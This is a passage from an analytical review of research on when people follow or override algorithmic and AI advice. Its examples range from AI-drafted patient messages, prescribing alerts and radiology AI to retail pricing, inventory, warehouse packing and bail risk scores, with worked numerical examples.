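Many drafts also had faults that a reader could find without knowing the patient. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* reports that, of 139 AI replies to general questions in primary care messages, 40% had shortcomings in the information they gave and 37% in how they asked for more. Among 62 replies to clerical requests, 53% had shortcomings in the information. The model in that study could see patients' medications but not their clinic notes. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies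 May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes similar problems in a newer Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context.

Style mattered too. At Stanford, clinicians complained most often about tone, and several found the drafts too long. One wanted only to tell a patient that a refill was on its way, but the draft was almost a whole letter. In New York, doctors preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

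The faults reviewers found suggest that clinicians were often right to start again, but none of these studies graded each ignored draft, so the exact share is unknown.

### Time saved and effort saved

Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 25 doctors to get the drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later, and also tracked 70 colleagues who never got them. With drafts, doctors spent 22% longer reading before they began to reply, and their replies were 18% longer. They spent 6% less time writing, but that difference could be due to chance. For a typical message, this means about six more seconds of reading and perhaps four fewer of writing.

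The extra reading is time spent checking the draft, and the Dutch figures show a similar trade-off. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft typically spent 53 seconds before starting and 74 seconds writing, compared with 34 and 88 for those who started from a blank reply. The typical total was about two and a half minutes for both groups. These clinicians chose which drafts to use, so the comparison is weaker than the one in San Diego. In New York, patients got their answers about 7% sooner, but a quicker answer doesn't necessarily mean less work for staff.

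Garcia and colleagues also found no change in time, but clinicians' average score for mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

If that is right, the tool is useful. Measuring only time leaves out how hard the work is, and exhausted doctors are more likely to cut their hours or quit. A hospital could reasonably pay for drafts that made the work easier, as long as patients did not mind the longer replies and busy doctors did not miss errors in the drafts.

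However, the evidence that drafts caused the improvement is weak. The Stanford study had no control group, only 73 people completed both surveys, and people trying a new tool may report feeling better because they expect to. Gastroenterology doctors and advanced practitioners also used an average of only about one draft each in five weeks, yet the mental load score of those who answered the surveys fell from 65 to 48. Even if these respondents used several times as many drafts as their colleagues, so few drafts could hardly have made their whole inbox that much easier.

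*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in real-world pilots at other hospitals used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians thought their burden had fallen. A hospital could test whether it had by giving the tool to a random half of its staff first, as in San Diego, and surveying both halves before the rest get access.

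### Medication alerts and expert judgement

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software can compare it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If the prescription breaks a rule, such as a limit for people with weak kidneys, the software shows an alert. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than a language model. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway.

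Doctors override most alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three heart wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). Computer logs can understate the rate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many doctors who seemed to obey an alert later entered the same prescription again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

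Some researchers have examined patients' records to judge whether individual overrides were appropriate. This measures *optimal disregard* much more directly than the support and programming studies do, because the researchers check how following the ignored suggestion would have affected the patient.

The results depend heavily on the type of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers took eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496, or 68%, appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78% of them, and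 reviewers judged 85 of 289 sampled overrides, or 29%, appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function.

If the sampled overrides were typical, 100 alerts of each type would divide as follows:

| | Followed | Appropriately overridden | Inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 40 | 41 | 19 |
| Kidney function | 22 | 23 | 55 |

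The type of alert that prescribers overrode more often had the smaller share of justified overrides, which is the reverse of what we would expect if they were good at ignoring only the useless alerts. The two studies used different criteria and samples, and the interaction study deliberately chose frequent overriders, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the gap between 68% and 29% is large enough to show that an override rate of 60% or 80% is weak evidence of whether prescribers were right.

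Expert reviewers can misjudge an override because they rely on the record and haven't seen the patient, as the doctor has. A doctor may know that someone has taken two drugs together for years without trouble, or may have arranged a blood test by phone. If nobody wrote this down, a sensible override looks careless. Reviewers can also be too lenient if they believe a plausible reason that a hurried doctor entered just to close the warning.

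The reviewers also judged risk rather than harm. The inappropriate overrides in the interaction study put patients at greater risk of, for example, a sharp fall in blood pressure, but many of these patients would have come to no harm. Both samples contained only overrides, so they cannot be used to measure how often *over-reliance* led a doctor to obey a bad alert and withhold a drug the patient needed.

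### Alert fatigue

People who see many useless warnings tend to start dismissing the useful ones too, which is called alert fatigue. A doctor has to read a warning to tell whether it matters, but if nearly all the recent ones were pointless, closing the next one unread saves time and usually does no harm.

Suppose a system shows a doctor 10 serious warnings a month, and the doctor heeds 8. The hospital then adds 90 trivial ones. The doctor starts clicking through them all and heeds only 3 of the serious ones. At 5 seconds each, dismissing the trivial warnings takes seven and a half minutes a month, but that lost time matters less than the 5 serious warnings the doctor would previously have heeded.

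Evaluating each alert separately would miss this harm. Any one of the 90 trivial warnings takes only seconds to dismiss and might occasionally help someone, so each may seem worth keeping. The formula for the average value of a suggestion also misses the harm if one assumes that people follow a fixed share of good suggestions. With alert fatigue, that share falls as the number of bad suggestions grows.

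Even the expert reviews can mislead here. Before the change, the doctor overrode 2 warnings, both wrongly. Afterwards the doctor overrode 97, of which 90 were trivial, so reviewers would judge 93% of the overrides appropriate. The doctor's record would look much better, although patients were less safe because wrong overrides rose from 2 to 7. Hospitals therefore need to track how many serious warnings doctors miss, as well as the share of overrides that reviewers approve.

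The kidney study offers some evidence of alert fatigue. Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for those who received fewer. But the overrides could also be causing the extra alerts, since a doctor who overrides an alert leaves the patient on the drug, and the same warning may return at the next prescription. Doctors who see many kidney alerts may also treat sicker patients, for whom the alternatives are worse. A hospital could test for fatigue by switching off low-value alerts for randomly chosen doctors and checking whether they heed more of the important ones.

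Drafted replies could have a similar problem. NYU's press release *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the mental effort of reviewing a constant stream of AI text as one possible reason staff used so few drafts. Writing drafts only for messages likely to benefit would reduce that effort and might make staff more willing to read the remaining drafts.

### How radiologists combine AI with their own reading

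Alerts and drafted replies don't show how doctors weigh a suggestion against their own opinion, because nobody records that opinion first. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured both. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of particular abnormalities. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same case with and without AI. One of these versions left at least two weeks between the readings so that radiologists would forget the case.

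The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers judged answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than either alone.

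On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, or when they had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form,

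log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

where odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have b = d = 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The best-fitting model has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading.

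Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by 10. The chance should rise to 71%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to about 35%.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can explain why the AI sometimes made them worse. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain it alone, since a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 15% of patients, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 50%, and the AI says 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate, because 30% is above the usual rate. But if the AI normally gives 50% for shadows like this one, its lower figure is a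 reason to lower the estimate.

The researchers calculated that radiologists who made this mistake would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and seeing the AI's prediction did increase their error in those cases. In another 25%, where the researchers' model predicts an improvement, their error fell by about twice as much. It rose slightly in the remaining half, so there was almost no change overall.

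Only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason they gave it little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, rather than because they underestimated the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Martin's reanalysis of the radiology data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

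### Who should decide which cases

Because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own information poorly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The AI would take the cases it is confident about, and radiologists would take most of the uncertain ones. The best division also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. In their calculation for one common abnormality, which assumes a radiologist's time costs $10, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in about half of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

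The fact-checking experiment led to a slightly different policy. The AI would also decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people, but people would see its prediction. Seeing the prediction barely improved their performance, so whether to show it matters less than which cases to automate.

The radiology result has several limits. The researchers considered one abnormality at a time, while a real report covers many. The AI dates from 2019. Radiologists saw 50 examples of its output beforehand, but did not have months of working with it to learn when it was wrong. The researchers calculate that if training could correct the radiologists' two mistakes, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance.

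### Five years of AI in a hospital system

Radiologists who work with an AI for years change how they respond to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings in the first year, but only about 12% by the second year.

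These agreement rates include clots that the radiologist would have spotted anyway, and the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the AI's alert arrived in nearly all cases. The fall in rejections is more informative, but radiologists may have either learned that the alerts were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged, which is reassuring but doesn't show which explanation is right.

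Radiologists also seemed to differ greatly. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no positive findings, while the 5% who disagreed most rejected about half or more. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because a typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so received only about seven positive findings a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each finding, about 40% would reject none in a year, and one in 24 would reject at least three of the seven.

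Later scans give only limited evidence of who was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient returned for another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the new scan in 54% of cases. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. Few patients had a second scan, and doctors probably ordered one mainly for those who worried them.

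## Retail managers, stock workers and packers

Shops and warehouses used software to advise their staff long before language models could draft replies to patients. The systems that retailers use for prices, stock and packing forecast demand from past records, or calculate the best price, quantity or box. Each recommendation is a number or a choice from a list, so a company can easily record when staff depart from it and measure the results in money or time. Some retailers have also run experiments in which they stopped staff from overriding the system, which would be hard for a hospital to do with its doctors. These experiments measure the combined value of many overrides, but seldom show whether a particular override was right.

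### Markdown prices at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. During each end-of-season sale, one manager per country decides each week how far to mark down each group of products. In 2008 Zara adopted a system that forecasts demand and calculates which prices should bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale. The manager can replace a recommended price with a different one, and the system then updates its revenue forecast.

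A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations willingly, because their incentive pay rose with revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the system but could override it. In the other countries, franchise companies ran the stores and could set prices as they liked.

Managers followed the system less than Zara had hoped. These are their decisions during the winter 2010 sale, when Zara operated in 56 countries:

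| Price the manager set | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone. The median recommended markdown in a given week was zero, while the median markdown that managers chose was about 20%.

The Zara managers' adherence rate of 61% is higher than the support agents' 38%, but a manager has to choose a price in every case. At least half of the recommendations were to keep the old price, so managers could follow many of them by doing nothing. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that the data cannot show whether the system persuaded managers or they already had the same price in mind.

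### The pull of unsold stock

Before they had the system, managers worked from weekly reports on stock and sales. They usually cut a price if the products were selling too slowly to sell out before the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price groups. Zara's rules did not allow managers to separate merged groups again, so each merger left them with fewer prices to set. Most managers aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock.

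Selling all of a shop's stock can bring in less money than leaving some unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and could sell 85 of them at €50 or all 100 at €40. The higher price brings in €4,250 and the lower one €4,000, even if the 15 leftover coats are worth nothing. A manager who looks mainly at the stock report will still be tempted to choose €40.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers kept following their old rule, which would be an example of status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the existing way of doing things. Each additional week it would take to sell the stock raised the chance that managers would override the system by about one percentage point. When they did override it, they typically ended up with one fewer price group than the system recommended. The system's screen still displayed the old stock figures prominently, which may have encouraged managers to keep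 using the old rule.

A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two kinds of manager. For each additional price group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, though the franchise result is statistically weaker. Both groups may have been saving effort, the first by falling back on the familiar rule and the second by leaving the decision to the system. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of Zara's own stores, who all set prices at the Spanish headquarters, may also have wanted to prove themselves in front of their colleagues.

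Managers' desire to clear stock explains only part of the low adherence. Ten more weeks of stock would raise the chance of an override by only about nine percentage points, but managers of Zara's own stores overrode 39% of recommendations on average. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that company records cannot prove that a particular bias caused the overrides. Some managers may have known about a local holiday or a trend the forecast missed.

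The records also don't show how much revenue each override gained or lost. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, a summary from Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's business school, reports that managers who more often overrode the system achieved less revenue. But this comparison is between managers in different countries, where sales could differ for many other reasons. The pilot is better evidence that the old prices were too low on average, but it tested the whole system in two countries and did not measure the value of individual overrides.

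### Making revenue easier to read

In the summer sale of 2011, Zara tried to raise adherence by having the system show managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. A manager who started with stock worth €100,000 and had earned €45,000 from clearance sales would see a score of 45. This had no clear effect on adherence, perhaps because managers couldn't tell whether 45 was good.

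A year later, Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. Adherence at franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with Zara's own stores. The change differed according to how often franchise managers had followed the system before:

| Earlier adherence of franchise managers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | +5.5 |
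| Third quarter | +0.1 |
| Highest quarter | −4.7 |

Regression to the mean probably explains some of this pattern, as with the support agents whose adherence was low in their first month, but it cannot explain why franchises as a whole improved.

The comparison with Zara's own stores is imperfect, because every country got the new screen at the same time. Managers of Zara's own stores had asked for changes to the screen and may have responded to them too, which would make the 9.5-point estimate too low. Franchises might also have been catching up for other reasons. Both adherence and the revenue score were higher in 2013 than in 2010, but other changes in the business over those three years could have contributed. Average adherence was still below 70%.

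### Car parts with and without a sales history

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured the value of overrides more directly, at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products that particular stores should stop selling, and its merchants, who managed the product range, could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen group of about 15% of the stores and the merchants' decision in the rest.

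Merchants overrode the software 71% of the time (cited in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). Their adherence rate of about 29% was lower than the support agents'. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Stores were randomly assigned to follow the software, so this loss cannot be due to merchants keeping products mainly in weaker stores.

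Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. For a typical product in a typical store, their advantage on growing products was larger than their disadvantage on the rest. They lost money overall because the retailer had many more mature and declining products.

*Private information* can explain this. The software forecasts sales from past sales, and a new part has few. If a store has sold only three sets of brake pads for a car launched two years ago, the software may flag the pads for removal, but a merchant knows that many of these cars will soon need their first replacement pads. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the records already contain most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to reflect attachment to a product that used to sell well.

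However, merchants could also have beaten the software on new products without knowing anything special. A forecast based on three sales is poor, and a simple rule such as "keep every new product for two years" might do better. The retailer could test this by comparing the merchants' choices with such a rule. If merchants kept the right new products and dropped the wrong ones, they had useful information. If the rule did just as well, the retailer should correct the software, and the overrides would be unnecessary.

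In either case, a general campaign for higher adherence would be a clumsy remedy. Suppose a retailer's overrides earn €3 on each of 100 growing products and lose €1 on each of 900 older ones, for a total loss of €600. Banning all overrides would avoid that loss, but allowing them only for growing products would earn €300.

In a later experiment at an American spare parts chain, merchants could adjust the demand forecast that an algorithm used to make stock decisions (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). Their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants (reported in an appendix).

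The two results are compatible if merchants are better at judging demand than at deciding how to respond to it. A merchant may be right that sales of a part will double but wrong about how much more stock that justifies. A merchant who changes the forecast makes the first judgement and leaves the second to the algorithm. The experiments probably differed in other ways too, so the whole gap between a 5.77% loss and a 4.92% gain cannot be attributed to where merchants intervened.

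Both experiments suggest that human judgement is most useful where data are scarce. In the later experiment, merchants added the most value on products with high margins, little sales history and large suppliers, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent research in the journal *Management Science*.

### A limit on overrides in vending machines

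A company that cannot tell in advance which overrides will be good can limit their number and let workers choose which ones to make. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a large Chinese company where an AI system decides how to restock more than 59,000 smart vending machines with about 4,000 products. The researchers randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One group could not override the system, one could override it freely, and one could make no more than two downward overrides per machine. A downward override means stocking less of a product than the system had decided.

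| Freedom to override | Change in inventory | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Lower inventory saves money because the company ties up less cash in stock and throws away fewer expired products. But the free overrides probably lost the company more than they saved. In an invented example, a machine holds €1,000 of stock and sells €3,000 of goods a month at a 30% margin. Free overrides would reduce its stock by €19.50 and its monthly sales by €35.70, lowering monthly profit by about €10.70. If holding stock costs 25% of its value per year, the saving is only about 40 cents a month. The overrides would be worthwhile only if they prevented a lot of waste.

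With the limit, workers achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in inventory without the loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to better choices of which products to override. Unlimited overrides let a worker act on even slight doubts, but a worker with only two has to compare those doubts and will usually act on the strongest.

For example, suppose a worker wants to reduce the quantities of six products in a machine. The worker has a specific reason for two of the reductions, such as an office closing for a week, and each of these has an 80% chance of being right. The other four are based only on a vague feeling that the machine looks too full, and each has a 40% chance of being right. A right reduction saves €3 and a wrong one loses €4 in missed sales. On average, each reduction made for a specific reason gains 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = €1.60, and each of the others loses €1.20.

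| Overrides allowed | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | €0 |
| 1 | €1.60 |
| 2 | €3.20 |
| 3 | €2.00 |
| 6 | −€1.60 |

The limit works in this example because the worker can tell strong reasons from weak ones. If the worker picked two of the six reductions at random, the expected loss would be about 53 cents, which is better than allowing unlimited overrides but worse than allowing none.

The experiment suggests that workers with a limit chose which products to override more carefully, rather than simply overriding less. If the limit had removed overrides at random, the loss of sales should have shrunk from 1.19% to about 0.8%, roughly in line with the reduction in inventory. Instead, Zhao and colleagues found no harm to sales. They also estimated the effect of the overrides that workers made only because the rules allowed them, which confirmed that workers with a limit chose better products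 to override. A small loss of sales could still have gone undetected, so the finding of no harm is less certain than the 1.28% fall in inventory.

The benefits were greatest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for products with growing sales. The finding on growing sales matches the result for car parts. If the limit works by making people rank their reasons, experience and incentives would also help, because experienced workers have better reasons and well-motivated workers rank them more carefully.

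*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a study by Fildes and others of four supply-chain companies, where small adjustments to an algorithm's sales forecasts tended to make them less accurate and large ones tended to improve them. People probably make large adjustments when they know something important and small ones when they just feel they ought to contribute. Limiting the number of overrides discourages these small adjustments.

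The best limit will vary between jobs. A limit of two overrides would be harmful where workers often know of five real problems, and some workers might treat it as a quota and use both when nothing was wrong. Zhao and colleagues simulated a personalised version of the policy, which increased the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. Because this result was simulated, it is weaker evidence than the results from the machines.

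### Blocking overrides that look bad

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested a different restriction, in which software chose which overrides to block. An algorithm sets nearly all of Zalando's discounts, and managers can then lower a price further (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Managers intervened in about 7% of daily prices. They know a lot about fashion trends, but each discount they propose applies in every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different discount for each country.

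The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only managers' interventions that the company expected to perform poorly, based on the difference in predicted profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking these interventions increased profits, most of all for the ones predicted to perform worst.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all interventions. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. Interventions that the company expected to do well had raised profits, so blocking them cancelled out the benefit of blocking the bad ones. Blocking only the interventions expected to do poorly again seemed to increase profits, but this time the effect could have been due to chance.

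Unlike the vending machine limit, Zalando's filter is most likely to block managers who know something the company's predictions leave out, because it uses those predictions to evaluate their prices. For example, a manager who sees a style going out of fashion before sales have dropped will propose a discount that looks unprofitable. In the first experiment, such cases were too rare to outweigh the bad interventions that the filter blocked. A company could combine the two methods by letting each manager override the filter a few times a week.

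### Boxes at Alibaba

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses followed an algorithm far more often than the merchants or Zara's managers did. For each order, the algorithm prescribes a box and how to arrange the items in it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that packers followed these instructions for 94.2% of packages.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In the first, the packer finds a better solution by using information the algorithm lacks. The algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so a packer could sometimes fit an order of clothes into a smaller box than the one prescribed. In the second, the packer can't or won't carry out a complicated arrangement and takes a larger box. Enforcing full adherence would have stopped the first kind as well as the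 second.

The researchers instead trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to switch to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Packers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower with the new algorithm.

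The shorter packing time matters more than the higher adherence. A warehouse can raise adherence by recommending what workers would have done anyway, much as a code editor can by hiding weak completions, but that doesn't by itself make packing more efficient. Here the change also saved time, presumably because packers spent less of it trying to fill boxes they would later abandon.

The new instructions may also have wasted cardboard and space in the delivery van. Under the old algorithm, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the packages singled out, so any larger box the new algorithm prescribed for these may have been unnecessary. Whether the change saves money depends on how much the extra cardboard and space cost compared with the packers' time.

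### Why the best decision can be bad advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study partial adherence mathematically. An algorithm usually recommends the plan that would work best if people followed all of it. If they follow only some of it, a different plan may lead to better results.

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation. The person has an existing routine, π_base, and the algorithm recommends a policy, π_alg. The person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise returns to the routine. What happens in practice is therefore a mixture of the two:

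π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

The usual approach is to choose the recommendations that would give the best results if the person always followed them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead choose the recommendations that give the best results given how often the person actually follows them.

In an invented example, a worker usually fills a sandwich machine on Monday and returns a week later, which earns €100 a week after waste. The best plan is to load it lightly on Monday and top it up on Thursday, which keeps the sandwiches fresher and earns €120. But if the worker loads it lightly and skips the Thursday visit, the machine runs out and earns only €60. Loading slightly less than usual on Monday, with no second visit, earns €108.

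Suppose the worker follows each piece of advice 60% of the time. If the system recommends the best plan, the worker carries out both steps with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, loads lightly but skips Thursday with probability 24%, and fills the machine as usual with probability 40%. Expected earnings are

0.36 × 120 + 0.24 × 60 + 0.40 × 100 = €97.60

which is less than the machine earned before the system existed. If the system recommends the slightly smaller load, expected earnings are 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 100 = €104.80.

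| Adherence rate | Recommending two visits | Recommending a slightly smaller load |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €95.00 | €104.00 |
| 60% | €97.60 | €104.80 |
| 80% | €106.40 | €106.40 |
| 90% | €112.60 | €107.20 |
| 100% | €120.00 | €108.00 |

Below 80% adherence, the less ambitious advice is better. Below about 67%, recommending the best plan is worse than offering no advice, even though the worker's routine is reasonable and each recommendation is correct if the worker also follows the other. For example, a light load on Monday is a good suggestion only if the worker comes back on Thursday. The formula for the average value of a suggestion does not account for this dependence, because it gives each suggestion a value of its own.

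Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence rate between 0 and 100%, there are cases in which recommending the best decisions does worse than the existing routine, with no upper limit on how much worse. In one of their examples, the advice makes things worse unless the person follows it more than 95% of the time.

Advice that takes adherence into account cannot do worse than the worker's routine, because the algorithm can always recommend that routine. With such advice, higher adherence never makes results worse. Once adherence is high enough, the best advice is to make the decision that would be best under perfect adherence. In a simulation of a machine that wears out and whose operator's routine is never to repair it, this was true at adherence rates of 88% or higher. At lower rates, advice that assumed perfect adherence performed up to 13% worse than the best advice.

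The problem does not arise when each decision has an immediate result and no effect on later decisions. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and follows the advice for 60% of them, the algorithm should still recommend the best treatment for each patient. Partial adherence here only reduces the benefit of the advice.

Alibaba's packages are also separate from one another, but the advice affects the chance of an override, and a failed attempt takes time. Suppose a tight box costs 50 cents in materials, delivery and labour, and a roomy one costs 53. If the packer tries the tight box, gives up and repacks, the total is 65 cents. When the chance of giving up is q, recommending the tight box costs 50 + 15q cents on average, so the roomy box is cheaper if q is above 20%. The tight box would cost an average of 54.4 cents at the 29.5% rate for the packages that Sun and colleagues singled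 out, and 50.9 cents at a rate of 5.8%. The warehouse should therefore change its advice only for packages with a high risk of an override.

The model's main weakness is that it treats every override as a return to routine, whatever the reason. The merchants who kept new car parts may have known something the software did not account for, and less demanding advice would not have captured that knowledge. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that combining human and algorithmic decisions can beat either alone when each corrects the other's mistakes. But their method assumes that the algorithm models the consequences of decisions accurately, which is doubtful for a product with three recorded sales.

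Advice adapted to how people respond also has to change as their behaviour changes. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes research on hotel pricing by Garcia and others, in which managers often left prices unchanged because changing them took effort. The algorithm exaggerated its recommendations to prompt them to act, but they still updated prices too rarely and lost revenue. A manager who came to trust the system and entered its prices exactly would then be following exaggerated advice. The paper reports that letting the algorithm set prices would have improved results substantially, even though the managers had valuable information that it lacked.

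## Bail judges and hiring managers

A retailer can enforce its software's decisions in randomly chosen stores and see whether profits rise. Few courts would let software decide who goes to jail in randomly chosen cases, so economists have looked for other ways to tell whether judges are right to override it. Their work on bail and a study of hiring are the strongest evidence that people often reject good advice by mistake.

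### How often judges overrode the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city between October 2016 and March 2020. After an arrest there, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under the law, judges are supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

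For each case, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. An algorithm calculates them by adding up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past arrests and pending charges. It recommends jail if the new-arrest score is 6, and otherwise release, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as a description of the alleged offence and whether the defendant is homeless. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

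| Algorithm's recommendation | Released | Detained | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Overall, judges overrode 18% of recommendations. Judges did pay attention to the recommendations, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

The algorithm recommended releasing 85% of defendants. Judges released 83%, because they detained some defendants the algorithm would have released and released almost as many it would have detained. They may have disagreed with the algorithm about who was risky, or strict and lenient judges may have balanced each other. Individual judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%.

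The override rate also depends partly on how much money defendants have. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released only if they leave jail before trial. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge sets bail, the decision counts as adherence if the defendant can pay and as an override otherwise.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge's misconduct rate is a poor measure of skill, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will have a low rate without being good at predicting anything. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with what the algorithm would achieve if it released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of a judge's overrides is

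Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release fewer people has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

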